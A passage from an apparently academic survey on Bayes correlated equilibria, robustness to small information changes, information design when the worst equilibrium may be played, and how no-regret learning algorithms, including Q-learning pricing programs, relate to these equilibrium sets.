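Carol and Dan's payoffs in state b serve as the model. Both get 1 if they both play B, a player who plays B alone gets −2, and playing A always yields 0. Both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. A player prefers A if the other plays A with a probability above 1/3, so a player prefers B only if the other plays B with a probability above 2/3.

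The email game shows that joint play of B is not robust. Suppose the probability of state b is 0.99 instead of 0.4, the confirmations are still endless, and joint play of B in state a carries the tiny penalty. By the same induction as before, both players still always play A, although the payoffs are those of state b 99 per cent of the time.

Joint play of A cannot unravel in this way. Suppose that in 1 per cent of cases at least one player has a special reason to play B, and that other players switch to B when they find it worthwhile. When a player switches after signals with total probability m, the other must already be playing B in at least two thirds of those cases. In those cases both players now play B, and in the remaining cases, with probability at most m/3, the switcher is the only one playing B. The probability that exactly one player plays B therefore has a net fall of at least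 m/3, while the probability that anyone plays B rises by at most m/3. Since the first probability starts at no more than 1 per cent, the second can rise by at most 1 per centage point in total, so the switching stops before anyone plays B in more than 2 per cent of cases.

Kajii and Morris prove more generally that an equilibrium is robust if each player i wants to play his part whenever he gives a probability of at least pᵢ to the others playing theirs, and the numbers pᵢ add up to less than 1. The sum is 2/3 for joint play of A and 4/3 for joint play of B. In almost every game with two players and two actions, exactly one equilibrium is robust. With ten identical players, however, the condition requires each to be willing to play his part when he gives a probability of less than 1/10 to all the others playing theirs.

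Some games have no robust equilibrium. In one example, three players stand in a ring and each chooses heads, tails or safe. Choosing safe gives a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the player before him chose the other face, −1 if he chose the same face, and 0 if he chose safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose safe, and anyone who deviated would do strictly worse.

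Now suppose that after some rare signal the first player has an overriding reason to choose heads. A second player who gives this a probability of 2/3 expects at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from tails, which is better than safe. Chance again draws a number and tells each player only which block of three consecutive numbers it falls in. If each player's blocks start one number later than the previous player's, the first two numbers in any block fall in the previous player's block that started one number earlier. Apart from some shorter blocks at the start, each player then gives a probability of just over 2/3 to the previous player having already switched from safe to a known face. The switching therefore spreads to every block, and nobody ever chooses safe.

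These results depend on allowing very many signals. Kajii and Morris show that if the nearby games have a bounded number of states, or if the players' signals are independent, then every equilibrium in which a player who deviates does strictly worse is robust. An analyst who thinks long chains of reasoning about signals are unrealistic can therefore worry much less about small errors.

### Equilibria that maximise a potential

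Morris and Ui use potential functions to give a sufficient condition for local robustness in models with incomplete information. A game has a potential function v if, whenever a single player changes his action, his payoff changes by the same amount as v. For Carol and Dan's payoffs in state b, we can set v to 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 otherwise. A player's payoff falls by 2 if he alone switches from joint play of A and by 1 if he alone switches from joint play of B, and v falls by the same amounts. Joint play of A has the higher potential and is also the robust equilibrium.

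The function v may depend on the state. Morris and Ui prove that if exactly one belief-invariant rule maximises the expected value of v, that rule is a locally robust equilibrium. If several rules do, the set of maximisers is robust, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to at least one rule in that set.

Eve and Frank always get the same payoff, so that payoff is a potential function. Its expected value is 1 only if they always choose the same side in the match state and different sides in the differ state. If Frank chooses left with probability q, Eve must choose left with probability q in the match state and 1 − q in the differ state. Belief-invariance requires these two probabilities to be equal, so q is 1/2. The coin is therefore the only way to reach the maximum, and its outcome is locally robust.

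The proof starts with the players in a nearby game who have the same payoffs as in the model. If they all followed the rule that maximises the potential in the model, the expected potential would be almost as high as in the model, because the games are close. The proof shows that the nearby game has an equilibrium in which these players' behaviour gives an expected potential at least this high. If only one rule reaches the maximum in the model, their behaviour in this equilibrium must be close to that rule.

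The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and many games have no potential function. Morris and Ui also prove a version with generalised potentials, in which the recommendations may be sets of actions. Every game has a generalised potential, but in the least informative case the robust set contains every belief-invariant BCE, so the theorem rules none of them out. It does imply that if the model has only one belief-invariant BCE, that BCE is locally robust.

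### When the robust outcome needs no coin

In every state of a supermodular game, a player gains more from raising his action when the others raise theirs. Morris and Ui show that if such a game has a potential function and only one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximises it, that equilibrium is locally robust.

A belief-invariant rule that maximises the potential needs no correlating device if the game is supermodular and only one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximises the potential. Suppose we draw the rule's recommendations twice, independently. The players reach the maximum expected potential by following either draw. Because the game is supermodular, the expected potential when everyone plays the higher of his two recommendations, plus the expected potential when everyone plays the lower, is at least twice the maximum. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it. As the number of draws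 grows, a player's highest recommendation approaches the highest action that the rule ever recommends to a player with his beliefs. Always playing that action is an ordinary strategy that requires no device, and so is always playing the lowest. Both strategies maximise the potential, so if only one equilibrium does so, the highest and lowest actions must be the same, and the rule recommends only one action to a player with given beliefs.

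Eve and Frank's game is not supermodular, because a player wants to move in the same direction as the other player in one state and in the opposite direction in the other state.

An example from Morris and Ui uses the payoffs from Ann and Bob's game, in which a player who attacks gets θ if the other also attacks and θ − 1 otherwise. Let θ be 0.9 with probability 0.1, 0.81 with probability 0.09, and so on, with both numbers multiplied by 0.9 each time. The players' signals about θ overlap in the same way as Eve's and Frank's signals about n. The game has three equilibria in which nobody randomises:

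| Equilibrium | Expected potential | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both always attack | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Neither ever attacks | 0.53 | 0 |
| Each attacks only if θ is likely to be above about one half | 0.71 | 0.31 and 0.34 |

The potential is θ if both attack, 1 − θ if both stay out, and 0 otherwise. The third equilibrium maximises this potential, so it is locally robust. In this equilibrium both players attack when θ is 0.53 or more, neither attacks when it is 0.43 or less, and only one attacks when it is 0.48. Since θ is always positive, both would do better if they always attacked, so local robustness does not select the best equilibrium for the players.

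### How close is close enough?

So far we have fixed what counts as a nearby game and asked which equilibria survive. We can also ask how close two information structures must be for all their equilibrium outcomes to be close in every game. It is not enough for the players' beliefs to agree up to some high order, as the email game shows and Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris point out in *Topologies on Types*.

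In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) use approximate common knowledge to define when two information structures are close. An event is approximate common knowledge if everyone gives it a probability close to 1, everyone gives a probability close to 1 to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Two structures are close if, under each, it is very likely to be approximate common knowledge that the players' beliefs are close to beliefs that can occur under both. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel prove that no weaker definition would ensure close outcomes in every game. The outcomes they compare are those of belief-invariant BCE, with players allowed to fall slightly short of their best choice.

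This explains why one email worked better than a hundred. A public announcement would make the state common knowledge. If Carol sends a single email and Dan never replies, the result is similar, because the state is almost always approximate common knowledge. When the email arrives, Dan knows that the state is b, and Carol is 99 per cent sure that he knows. With endless confirmations, each player always thinks there is a roughly even chance that the network lost their last email, so state b is never approximate common knowledge.

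Bergemann and colleagues prove that closeness is enough by starting with an equilibrium under one structure and keeping the players' behaviour almost unchanged wherever the similarity of beliefs is approximate common knowledge. Everyone else plays a best response, and those who kept their behaviour can gain very little by changing it. They prove that closeness is necessary by constructing a game for any two structures that are not close. The players earn points for reporting their beliefs accurately and also play a coordination game like the email game. Some players report beliefs that are possible under only one of the structures, and their choices start a chain of eliminations that happens only under that structure.

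The result does not hold in this form for Bayes Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in the match state Eve and Frank both see heads with probability 0.51 and both see tails with probability 0.49. In the differ state they see opposite faces, with each equally likely to see heads. A player who sees heads assigns the match state probability 0.505, and one who sees tails assigns it 0.495. Both players' beliefs are always close to even odds, so this structure is close to the one in which nobody learns anything. But it has a Bayes Nash equilibrium in which both players always get 1, while in every Bayes Nash equilibrium of the analyst's model their expected payoff is 1/2. The set of belief-invariant BCE does not jump in this way, because it already includes the outcome with the coin.

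Bergemann and colleagues show that tiny differences in beliefs can replace a correlating device in this way whenever there are at least two payoff states, though the result may be only an approximate equilibrium. They also prove that every information structure is close to a simple one, meaning one with finitely many signals, each of which leaves the player with different probabilities for the payoff states. Someone choosing what the players learn can therefore consider only simple structures and lose almost nothing.

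## Choosing what agents know when the worst equilibrium may be played

A designer who chooses what the players learn also has to consider which equilibrium they will play afterwards, because the information that makes the desired outcome possible may allow others as well. An analyst can avoid this question by making robust predictions, which are true of every BCE. By the equivalence theorem, the BCEs cover every equilibrium under every information structure. For example, Carol and Dan's 4/15 limit on playing B alone holds whichever equilibrium they play.

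Bergemann and Morris write this as two different problems. The designer chooses an information structure C, the players reach some Bayes Nash equilibrium b under it, and she gets V(C, b). An optimistic designer solves

max over C of [ max over b of V(C, b) ],

and a cautious one solves

max over C of [ min over b of V(C, b) ].

A linear program that finds the best BCE solves the optimistic problem, where the players play the equilibrium the designer prefers, but not the cautious problem, where they may play the worst one. Obeying the designer's recommendations is an equilibrium, but there may be others. With a single player the two problems hardly differ, because he has more than one optimal strategy only when he is indifferent between actions.

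Allowing for bad equilibria can also make predictions uninformative. Gabriel Carroll asked in 2016 how inefficient trade between a buyer and a seller could be if each knows his own value for the good. His model always has an equilibrium without trade, so the lower bound on trade over all equilibria is zero. He therefore looked for the information structure that is worst for trade when the two always play their best equilibrium. This gives a more informative bound, but it depends on the assumption that people play that equilibrium.

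### Recommendations that leave a bad equilibrium

*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which recommendations are not enough. Grace and Henry each choose left or right. Each has a target, which is independently left or right with equal odds. One of them is the leader and the other the follower, also with equal odds. At first they know neither their targets nor their roles.

The leader gets 0 from choosing the target and −1 from missing it, whatever the follower does. These are the payoffs when Grace leads, with hers first and the designer's in brackets:

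| Grace leads | Henry chooses his target | Henry misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace chooses her target** | 0, 0 (1) | 0, −1 (−½) |
| **Grace misses it** | −1, −2 (−½) | −1, 1 (0) |

When Henry leads, the players' payoffs are reversed. The designer wants both to choose their targets, and the obvious way to achieve this is to recommend the target to each of them privately. Since a recommendation can only be "left" or "right", it tells them nothing about their roles. Each therefore averages over the two roles:

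| Average over roles | Henry chooses his target | Henry misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace chooses her target** | 0, 0 (1) | −1, −1 (−½) |
| **Grace misses it** | −1, −1 (−½) | 0, 0 (0) |

If Henry obeys, Grace gets 0 from obeying and −1 from doing the opposite. If Henry does the opposite, she gets −1 from obeying and 0 from doing the opposite. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to obey and also for both to do the opposite, and a player who deviated from either would lose 1. The designer gets 1 if both obey and 0 if both do the opposite. In every other equilibrium, each player hits the target half the time, and the designer gets ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (−½) = 0.

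Now suppose that she also announces who leads. The leader chooses the target whatever the follower does. The follower can predict this and chooses the target too, because choosing it gives 0 and missing it gives −1. This is the only equilibrium, so the designer is sure to get 1.

Universal disobedience is an equilibrium only because the players are unsure of their roles. The announcement removes that uncertainty without changing what the designer wants anyone to do. Once the players know both their targets and their roles, the BCE set contains a single outcome, so her plan would work even if they had other information that she did not know about.

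Whitmeyer generalizes the example to a designer who assigns a value to the set of all payoffs she could get in equilibrium under a given scheme. The value must lie between the worst payoff and the best and change continuously with the set. He proves that she loses nothing in any game by considering only obedient recommendations if and only if she always values the set at its best payoff.

For an optimist, this follows from the equivalence theorem. Any other designer values some finite set of payoffs less than the best payoff in it. Whitmeyer adds actions to Grace and Henry's game so that recommending the targets produces exactly this set, while announcing the roles as well leaves only the best payoff. He also shows that no other scheme of recommendations gives her a value close to the best payoff. The theorem implies that a cautious designer cannot rule out needing extra messages without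 studying the game, but not that she needs them in every game.

### When the payoffs are certain

If the players already know the payoffs, recommendations are also enough for a designer who expects the worst equilibrium. Suppose the mediator in Chicken wants to maximize the drivers' total payoff. If he recommends (Yield, Yield) half the time and each of (Yield, Dare) and (Dare, Yield) a quarter of the time, the expected total is 10.5 when the drivers obey. But whatever he says, they can ignore him and play the Nash equilibrium in which one dares and the other yields, for a total of 9. No scheme can guarantee more than 9, and he can guarantee 9 by recommending that equilibrium. Grace and Henry could not ignore the announcement in the same way, because it changed the payoffs they expected from their actions.

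Richer messages may still help a designer who is neither fully optimistic nor fully pessimistic. Whitmeyer builds on another version of Chicken, which Indrajit Ray published in 2002. Each driver gets 5 if both yield and 4/3 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A driver wants to dare if the other dares with a probability below 3/4. With probability 1/8, the mediator recommends that both dare. With probability 7/8, the mediator recommends that only one dares, choosing each driver equally often.

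A driver who hears "dare" thinks that the other heard "dare" too with probability 2/9, so he should dare if the other obeys. If the other does the opposite of what he hears, the other will dare with probability 7/9, so it is better to yield. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other heard "dare", so he too should obey if the other obeys and do the opposite if the other does. Both obeying and both doing the opposite are again equilibria. Ray found richer private messages that still allow the obedient outcome but not the reversed one.

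Whitmeyer uses this to identify which designers can always rely on recommendations when payoffs are certain, assuming that higher payoffs never make a scheme less valuable to them. One such designer values a scheme at the larger of its worst payoff and its best payoff minus a fixed amount. A designer who values a scheme at the average of its best and worst payoffs cannot always rely on recommendations, because in some games she does strictly better with richer messages.

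### Starting a chain on purpose

In the email game, the chain of confirmations prevented Carol and Dan from coordinating on B. A designer can use the same kind of chain to make players coordinate. Suppose the designer wants Carol and Dan to play B. Their payoffs are those of state b, except that in 1 per cent of cases Carol has a reason to play B whatever Dan does, and only she knows when.

If she could choose the equilibrium, she would tell them nothing more and they would always play B. But in the worst equilibrium, only Carol would play B, and only in the 1 per cent of cases when she has her special reason. Bergemann and Morris describe a better scheme, which uses a randomly drawn number. The number is 1 when Carol has her special reason, 2 in just under 0.5 per cent of cases, 3 in just under 0.25 per cent, and so on. In all other cases there is no number, and both players are told so.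 When there is a number, Carol is told "1", "2 or 3", "4 or 5" and so on, while Dan is told "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and so on.

If Dan sees "1 or 2", he gives 1 a probability slightly above 2/3, which is just enough for him to join Carol in playing B. The chain then continues as in the email game, so both play B in almost 2 per cent of cases. The last section's argument about small errors shows that the designer cannot get above 2 per cent.

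A public announcement would do less well. She could announce "play B" in all of Carol's special cases and in half as many others, and Dan would be just willing to follow. The announcement would cover only 1.5 per cent of cases.

### Two firms and a cautious designer

The same method works when there is real uncertainty about whether the action is worthwhile. In 2020, Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva solved a symmetric investment game with two players and two states. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) uses a version with unequal costs. Investing costs 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. Each investor gains 3 if the other firm also invests and 9 if the state is good. The two states are equally likely, and a firm that does not invest gets 0.

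| Payoff from investing | Other firm stays out | Other firm invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1, bad state** | −7 | −4 |
| **Firm 2, bad state** | −8 | −5 |
| **Firm 1, good state** | 2 | 5 |
| **Firm 2, good state** | 1 | 4 |

The designer wants as many firms as possible to invest. If she can choose the equilibrium, she always recommends that firm 1 invest. She recommends that firm 2 invest whenever the state is good and 80 per cent of the time when it is bad. When firm 2 hears "invest", it gives the good state a probability of 5/9 and expects a payoff of 5/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 5 = 0, so it is just willing to obey. Firm 1 expects a payoff of 0.2. On average, 1.9 firms invest.

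But in another equilibrium, neither firm ever invests. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to stay out, its expected payoff from investing is ½ × 2 − ½ × 7 = −2.5. After hearing "invest", firm 2 would expect −3 from investing alone.

The simplest remedy is a public report that is always favourable in the good state and favourable just under 2/7 of the time in the bad one. A favourable report raises the probability of the good state to slightly above 7/9. Firm 1 then wants to invest even if firm 2 doesn't, and firm 2 wants to invest because firm 1 will. The expected number of investors is almost 1.29, and no public report can guarantee more.

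The designer can choose private signals so that, in the only equilibrium, both firms invest in the good state and almost half the time in the bad one.

| What the firms learn | Investors, best equilibrium | Investors, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendations that suit an optimist | 1.9 | 0 |
| The state | 1 | 1 |
| The best public report | just under 1.29 | just under 1.29 |
| The best private signals | just under 1.5 | just under 1.5 |

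### Sequential obedience

To find out what private signals can achieve, Morris and colleagues imagine that the designer invites players to take the high action, here investing, one at a time and in a random order. A player does not know his place in the order. He must strictly want to accept even if he expects only the players before him to do so. This is sequential obedience:

Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0 for every player i who is ever invited.

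Here ν(γ, θ) is the probability of order γ and state θ, and the sum runs over all states and all orders that include player i. The term dᵢ(γ, θ) is his gain from the high action when only the players before him in the order take it.

Suppose the designer always invites the firms to invest in the good state and does so half the time in the bad state. After an invitation, the good state has probability 2/3. Investing is then worth −1 to firm 1 if it invests alone and 2 if both firms invest. For firm 2, the corresponding values are −2 and 1. Let firm 1 come first two thirds of the time. Firm 1 expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and firm 2 expects 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. If the designer invites them slightly less often in the bad state, both expect a strict gain.

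She cannot do better than an average of 1.5 investors, which follows from adding the two firms' conditions. When both firms invest in the good state, their gains add up to 6 in either order (2 + 4 or 1 + 5). When both invest in the bad state, they lose 12 in total, or 6 per investor, while a single investor there loses 7 or 8. The good state occurs half the time, so it contributes at most one investor on average and an expected gain of 3. That gain can offset the losses from at most half an investor on average in the bad state.

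The private signals turn the imaginary order into a chain of reasoning. In the good state, there is a very small probability that both firms see the number 1. Otherwise, when the firms are to invest, a whole number from 0 upwards is drawn almost uniformly from a very long range, and each firm sees this number plus its place in the order. A firm that sees 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so it invests. A firm that sees 2 knows that the other will invest if the other saw 1, and sequential obedience ensures that this is enough for it to invest too. The same reasoning applies to 3, 4 and every later number. When the firms are not to invest, both learn that the state is bad.

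Morris and colleagues prove their result for all games in which each player has two actions and gains more from the high one when others take it. Such a game always has a smallest equilibrium, the one with the fewest high actions. An outcome can arise as the smallest equilibrium only if it is a BCE and satisfies sequential obedience. To prove this, they start with everybody taking the low action and let players switch to the high one, one at a time, when they strictly gain. The order of these switches satisfies sequential obedience.

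The converse requires a state in which everyone would take the high action whatever the others do, and in which the outcome sometimes has them all take it. If weak inequalities replace the strict ones, the conditions are linear, so a cautious designer can still use linear programming. Morris and colleagues show in a supplement that a designer who wants every equilibrium to produce the same outcome needs that outcome to satisfy a reversed version of sequential obedience as well.

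In the investment game, the cautious designer always has either both firms invest or neither, although their costs differ. The optimistic designer sometimes has firm 1 invest alone. Mathevet and colleagues also find that the players should always act together, but their players have equal costs, which makes the result less surprising. Morris and colleagues extend the result to games with a potential function, provided, among other conditions, that the players are not too different.

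Employers who pay bonuses for teamwork face a similar problem, because each worker may work only if the others do. With public contracts, the cheapest way to rule out a bad equilibrium is to pay one worker enough that he would work even if no one else did, the next enough that he would work if the first did, and so on, so even identical workers get unequal bonuses. Marina Halac and colleagues showed in 2021 that equal bonuses can be cheaper when contracts are private. In terms of sequential obedience, each worker then needs to gain from working only on average over his possible places in the order.

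However, the private chain relies on the firms learning nothing else. If both learned the state, they would invest only when it was good, and the average would fall from almost 1.5 to 1. The firms must also reason through many steps under the private chain, but only two under the public report. A designer who doubted that they would reason that far might reasonably settle for the public report's 1.29.

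The gap between 1.9 and 1.5 arises when the designer provides all the information at once. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies coordination games in which she can provide it over time. She stays silent while the players choose her preferred action. If they start to abandon it, she releases public information that is strong enough to make them return to it but not conclusive. This makes her best equilibrium the only one, so the gap disappears. She does not have to commit to this policy in advance, because carrying it out remains in her interest. But she must be able to observe the players and respond in time, which is impossible if they all choose once and at the same time.

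## Learning algorithms: do they end up inside the set?

Software that sets prices or bids usually learns by trying actions, recording what they earn and shifting towards those that did well, rather than by reasoning through chains of signals as the firms in the last section had to. The equivalence theorem concerns players in equilibrium, so it does not directly apply to such programs. But if the long-run frequencies of the programs' actions satisfy obedience and agree with the prior, every robust prediction still holds, however the programs reached those frequencies.

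### Two kinds of regret

Ivy and Jack each have a program that sends one order a day to an exchange, either North or South. They trade if both orders reach the same exchange. Ivy's program can also reach North through a broker, who charges 0.2 whether or not there is a trade. A trade is worth 1 to Ivy if her order is small and 2 if it is large. The size of the order is her type, and her program knows it before choosing. This is the program's record over 20 days:

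| Ivy's order | Her program's choice | Days | Jack at North | Jack at South | Ivy earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | North through the broker | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Small | South | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Large | South | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

External regret compares what a program earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same choices by the others. With large orders, always going to North would have earned 12 instead of 8, so the external regret is 0.4 a day. With small orders, the program earned 9 and no single action would have earned more than 5, so it has no external regret.

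Swap regret compares the record with the best rule of the form "wherever you chose this, choose that instead". With small orders, replacing the broker with a direct order to North would have saved 0.2 on each of five days. The swap regret is therefore 0.1 a day, even though there is no external regret.

It is important to calculate regret separately for each type. Always going to North would have earned 17 over all 20 days, the same as the program earned. Someone who pooled the days would find no external regret and miss the mistake with large orders.

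An algorithm has vanishing regret if its average regret goes to zero over time, whatever the other players do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that such an algorithm must randomize. If its choices were predictable, the environment could always give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The algorithm would then earn nothing, while some fixed action would earn 1 at least half the time. A standard solution is exponential weights, which chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a suitably tuned version has an expected external regret of at most 0.021 per round after 10,000 rounds. Other methods can turn any algorithm with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing swap regret.

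### From swap regret to obedience

Let μ_T(a, t, θ) be the share of the first T rounds in which the players had types t, the state was θ and they chose actions a. When player i had type tᵢ and chose aᵢ, his average gain per round from choosing a′ instead would have been

Σ μ_T(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)],

where the sum runs over the other players' actions and types and the state. This is the obedience sum with its sign reversed. If swap regret vanishes for every type, no such sum can stay positive, so obedience holds in the limit. If chance also draws the state and types afresh in each round from the same distribution, their frequencies approach the prior. The frequencies of play therefore get closer and closer to the set of BCE in which the players' types are their initial signals. They may keep moving around within the set.

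The programs do not need the prior or the other players' payoffs as input. Much of the earlier dispute about common priors also does not apply, because the prior here is just how often chance draws each state and list of types. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm whose total swap regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to CK√T, where C is the number of types and K the number of actions, so the average per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

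If each player has only two actions, vanishing external regret is enough. When a driver in Chicken compares his record with always yielding, only the rounds in which he dared change, so the comparison is the same as swapping "dare" for "yield". In the long run, two driving programs with vanishing external regret would therefore collide in at most one round in five.

### What external regret still allows

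With three or more actions, external regret is a weaker test. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proves that if external regret vanishes for every type of every player, play approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a plan for each player that assigns an action to each type, and no type could gain by ignoring the plan and always taking one fixed action. A player may still gain by deviating after hearing a particular recommendation.

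Suppose Jack's program alternates between North and South, and Ivy's does the same but always reaches North through the broker. She earns an average of 0.9 a day with small orders and 1.9 with large ones. A fixed action would earn at most 0.5 and 1 respectively, so she has no external regret. But no BCE allows this play, because half the time she pays the broker when going to North directly would earn her 0.2 more, whatever Jack does.

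The difference can be large in an auction. Suppose two programs bid in first-price auctions for objects that both know are worth 1. Their bids are always equal but vary from round to round. The shared bid is at most x in a share 0.368/(1 − x) of the rounds, for every x from 0 to 0.632, and averages 0.264. Each program wins half the time and earns (1 − 0.264)/2 = 0.368 per round. If one had always bid slightly more than x, it would have won in 0.368/(1 − x) of the rounds and gained about 1 − x each time, which also averages about 0.368 per round. Neither program therefore has external regret, although the seller gets only 0.264. In every BCE she would get 1, because the earlier inequality for winning bids rules out winning bids below the known value.

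Vanishing external regret does not rule out these examples, but a particular algorithm may avoid them. Exponential weights would soon stop using Ivy's broker, because the broker's score falls 0.2 further behind North's every day. A clever opponent can also exploit some of these algorithms. Hartline reports that an opponent facing a program with vanishing external regret may earn more than it would by committing to the best fixed strategy. Vanishing swap regret prevents this. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends that protection to players with types, using a stronger version of swap regret.

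### BCE that these learners cannot reach

Some BCE are not Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria either. One is the outcome in which an adviser's report persuades the investor to invest in 80 per cent of projects. A program that gets no such report cannot favour the good projects, so it must learn to stay out. Hartline and colleagues' definition includes this limit by having chance draw the plans independently of the types. A player's action can depend on his own type and on randomness he shares with the others, but not directly on anything he has not observed. This also rules out the coin that led Eve and Frank to match in one state and differ in the other.

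BCE excludes Ivy's broker but includes the adviser's report, so neither set contains the other. If the analyst does not know what data the programs receive, excluding the report would be a mistake. A program with a data feed he has overlooked has more types than he thinks. If its swap regret vanishes for each of those types, its play is still close to a BCE of his model, because extra initial signals can only shrink the set of BCE.

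### Learners who could have used another type's plan

Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, uses "Bayes correlated equilibria" differently from this report, for a family of concepts that includes four from Forges's list: strategic form and agent normal form correlated equilibria, communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions. In his model the players' types determine everything that matters for payoffs, so a Bayesian solution is the same as a BCE in the sense used here, with the types as initial signals.

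Fujii looks for learning rules that lead to communication equilibria, in which players must be willing to report their types truthfully as well as obey. Eliminating ordinary swap regret does not ensure truthful reporting. Suppose Jack is at each exchange half the time. Ivy's program has a plan for small orders that always picks the exchange where Jack will be, but it tosses a coin for large orders. Whatever the coin shows, Jack is equally likely to be at either exchange, so swapping one exchange for the other gains nothing. But the program would have earned 2 a day on large orders instead of 1 if it had used its small-order plan for them. Fujii's "untruthful swap regret" includes this comparison, because it measures what a program could have gained by using another type's plan, with or without swapping the actions in it.

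If this regret vanishes for every player, play approaches outcomes that are both communication equilibria and agent normal form correlated equilibria. Fujii gives an efficient algorithm whose regret depends on the number of types only through its logarithm, and proves that no algorithm can improve on the regret bound by more than a constant factor. Bayes Nash equilibria are much harder to compute. No efficient general method is known even for approximate equilibria of two-player games with a fixed number of actions.

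### How much welfare learners can lose

If learning bidders in a first-price auction have no external regret, they and the seller together get at least half the highest value on average. Suppose a bidder had always bid half his value. In each round, he would either have won and gained half his value, or lost because somebody else had bid at least that much. So his profit would have been at least half his value minus the actual winning bid. Because he has no external regret, his actual profit is at least as high on average. The result follows from applying this to whoever has the highest value in each round and adding the seller's revenue, which is the winning bid.

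A well-chosen random bid raises this to 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, the same as the earlier bound for bidders who know their own values. Hartline and colleagues prove the general result for "smooth" games, in which a similar inequality holds for some deviation by each player. The result requires the players' types to be independent. The guarantee is 50 per cent in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, and 25 per cent in one method of sharing bandwidth.

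These guarantees can depend on what the mediator knows. *The power of mediators* (Fujii 2025) studies games such as volunteers choosing tasks, where an extra person adds less if others are already helping. If types are independent, agent normal form correlated equilibria and communication equilibria always achieve at least half of the best possible welfare. Obedience alone guarantees at least 32 per cent, and in one example the worst obedient outcome achieves no more than 44 per cent. A mediator who knows everybody's type can therefore do more harm than one who must ask, but he can also do more good. In a narrower class of these games, he can always achieve the best possible welfare, while in some of them even the best Bayes Nash equilibrium achieves only about 63 per cent. When types are correlated, the worst-case guarantee for all these concepts falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number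 of players.

### When learners must reach the textbook auction equilibrium

Vanishing external regret sometimes leaves only one possible outcome. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) studies auctions in which bidders know their own values, which are independent draws from the same distribution. If bidding strategies are restricted to those that are smooth, the same for every bidder, and strictly increasing in value, the textbook equilibrium is the only Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium in both first-price and all-pay auctions.

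If bidders with different values may make the same bid, the first-price result also requires the distribution function to be strictly concave, which means that higher values are always less common than lower ones. Suppose instead that each of two bidders has a value of at most v with probability v², so that higher values are more common. The equilibrium bid is then 2v/3. Even a bidder certain to win at that price would gain only v/3, while tying at a bid of 0 would bring him v/2 on average. The bidders may therefore do better by making the same low bid. They cannot both bid 0 in every round, because a fixed bid just above 0 would then always win. But varying the bids can remove the external regret, as in the example with an average bid of 0.264.

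Ahunbay and Bichler acknowledge that bell-shaped distributions violate the concavity condition, and they know of no learning algorithm restricted to strictly increasing bids. Their convergence proof is also for a program that trains against copies of its own current strategy, a much more orderly setting than a market with unrelated programs. The all-pay result is more general, since it needs only mild conditions on the distribution.

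### Prices that no static BCE allows

Regret holds the other players' past actions fixed, which makes little sense if a rival would have reacted to a different choice. Pricing programs can react because they often use their rivals' last prices as an input.

The standard test is a simulated market from a 2020 article by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two firms each have a cost of 1 per unit, and firm 1 sells

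q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

units at price p₁ when its rival charges p₂. Each firm chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If they could choose any price, the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game would be 1.473, and the price that maximises their joint profit would be 1.925.

Obedience rules out high prices in this game step by step. Even if the rival charges 1.97, a firm's most profitable price is about 1.68, and it falls if the rival charges less. So neither firm would choose a price above 1.70, the next price on the list. Against a rival who charges at most 1.70, no price above 1.58 is worthwhile. Two more rounds reduce the limit to 1.54 and then 1.51. No BCE of the one-period game includes a price above 1.51.

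Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in this market. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price after each pair of previous prices. The average price was about 1.775, two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

This does not contradict the theorem about swap regret, because the programs' regret does not vanish. At a price of 1.775, each firm earns 0.322 per period, but it could earn 0.353 by charging about 1.60 if its rival's price stayed at 1.775.

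### Do the programs punish price cuts?

Calvano and colleagues' explanation was that the programs learn to punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the evidence for this. When they forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival lowered its price by 0.30 on average. Both programs then returned to their earlier pattern of prices in 98 per cent of pairs. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

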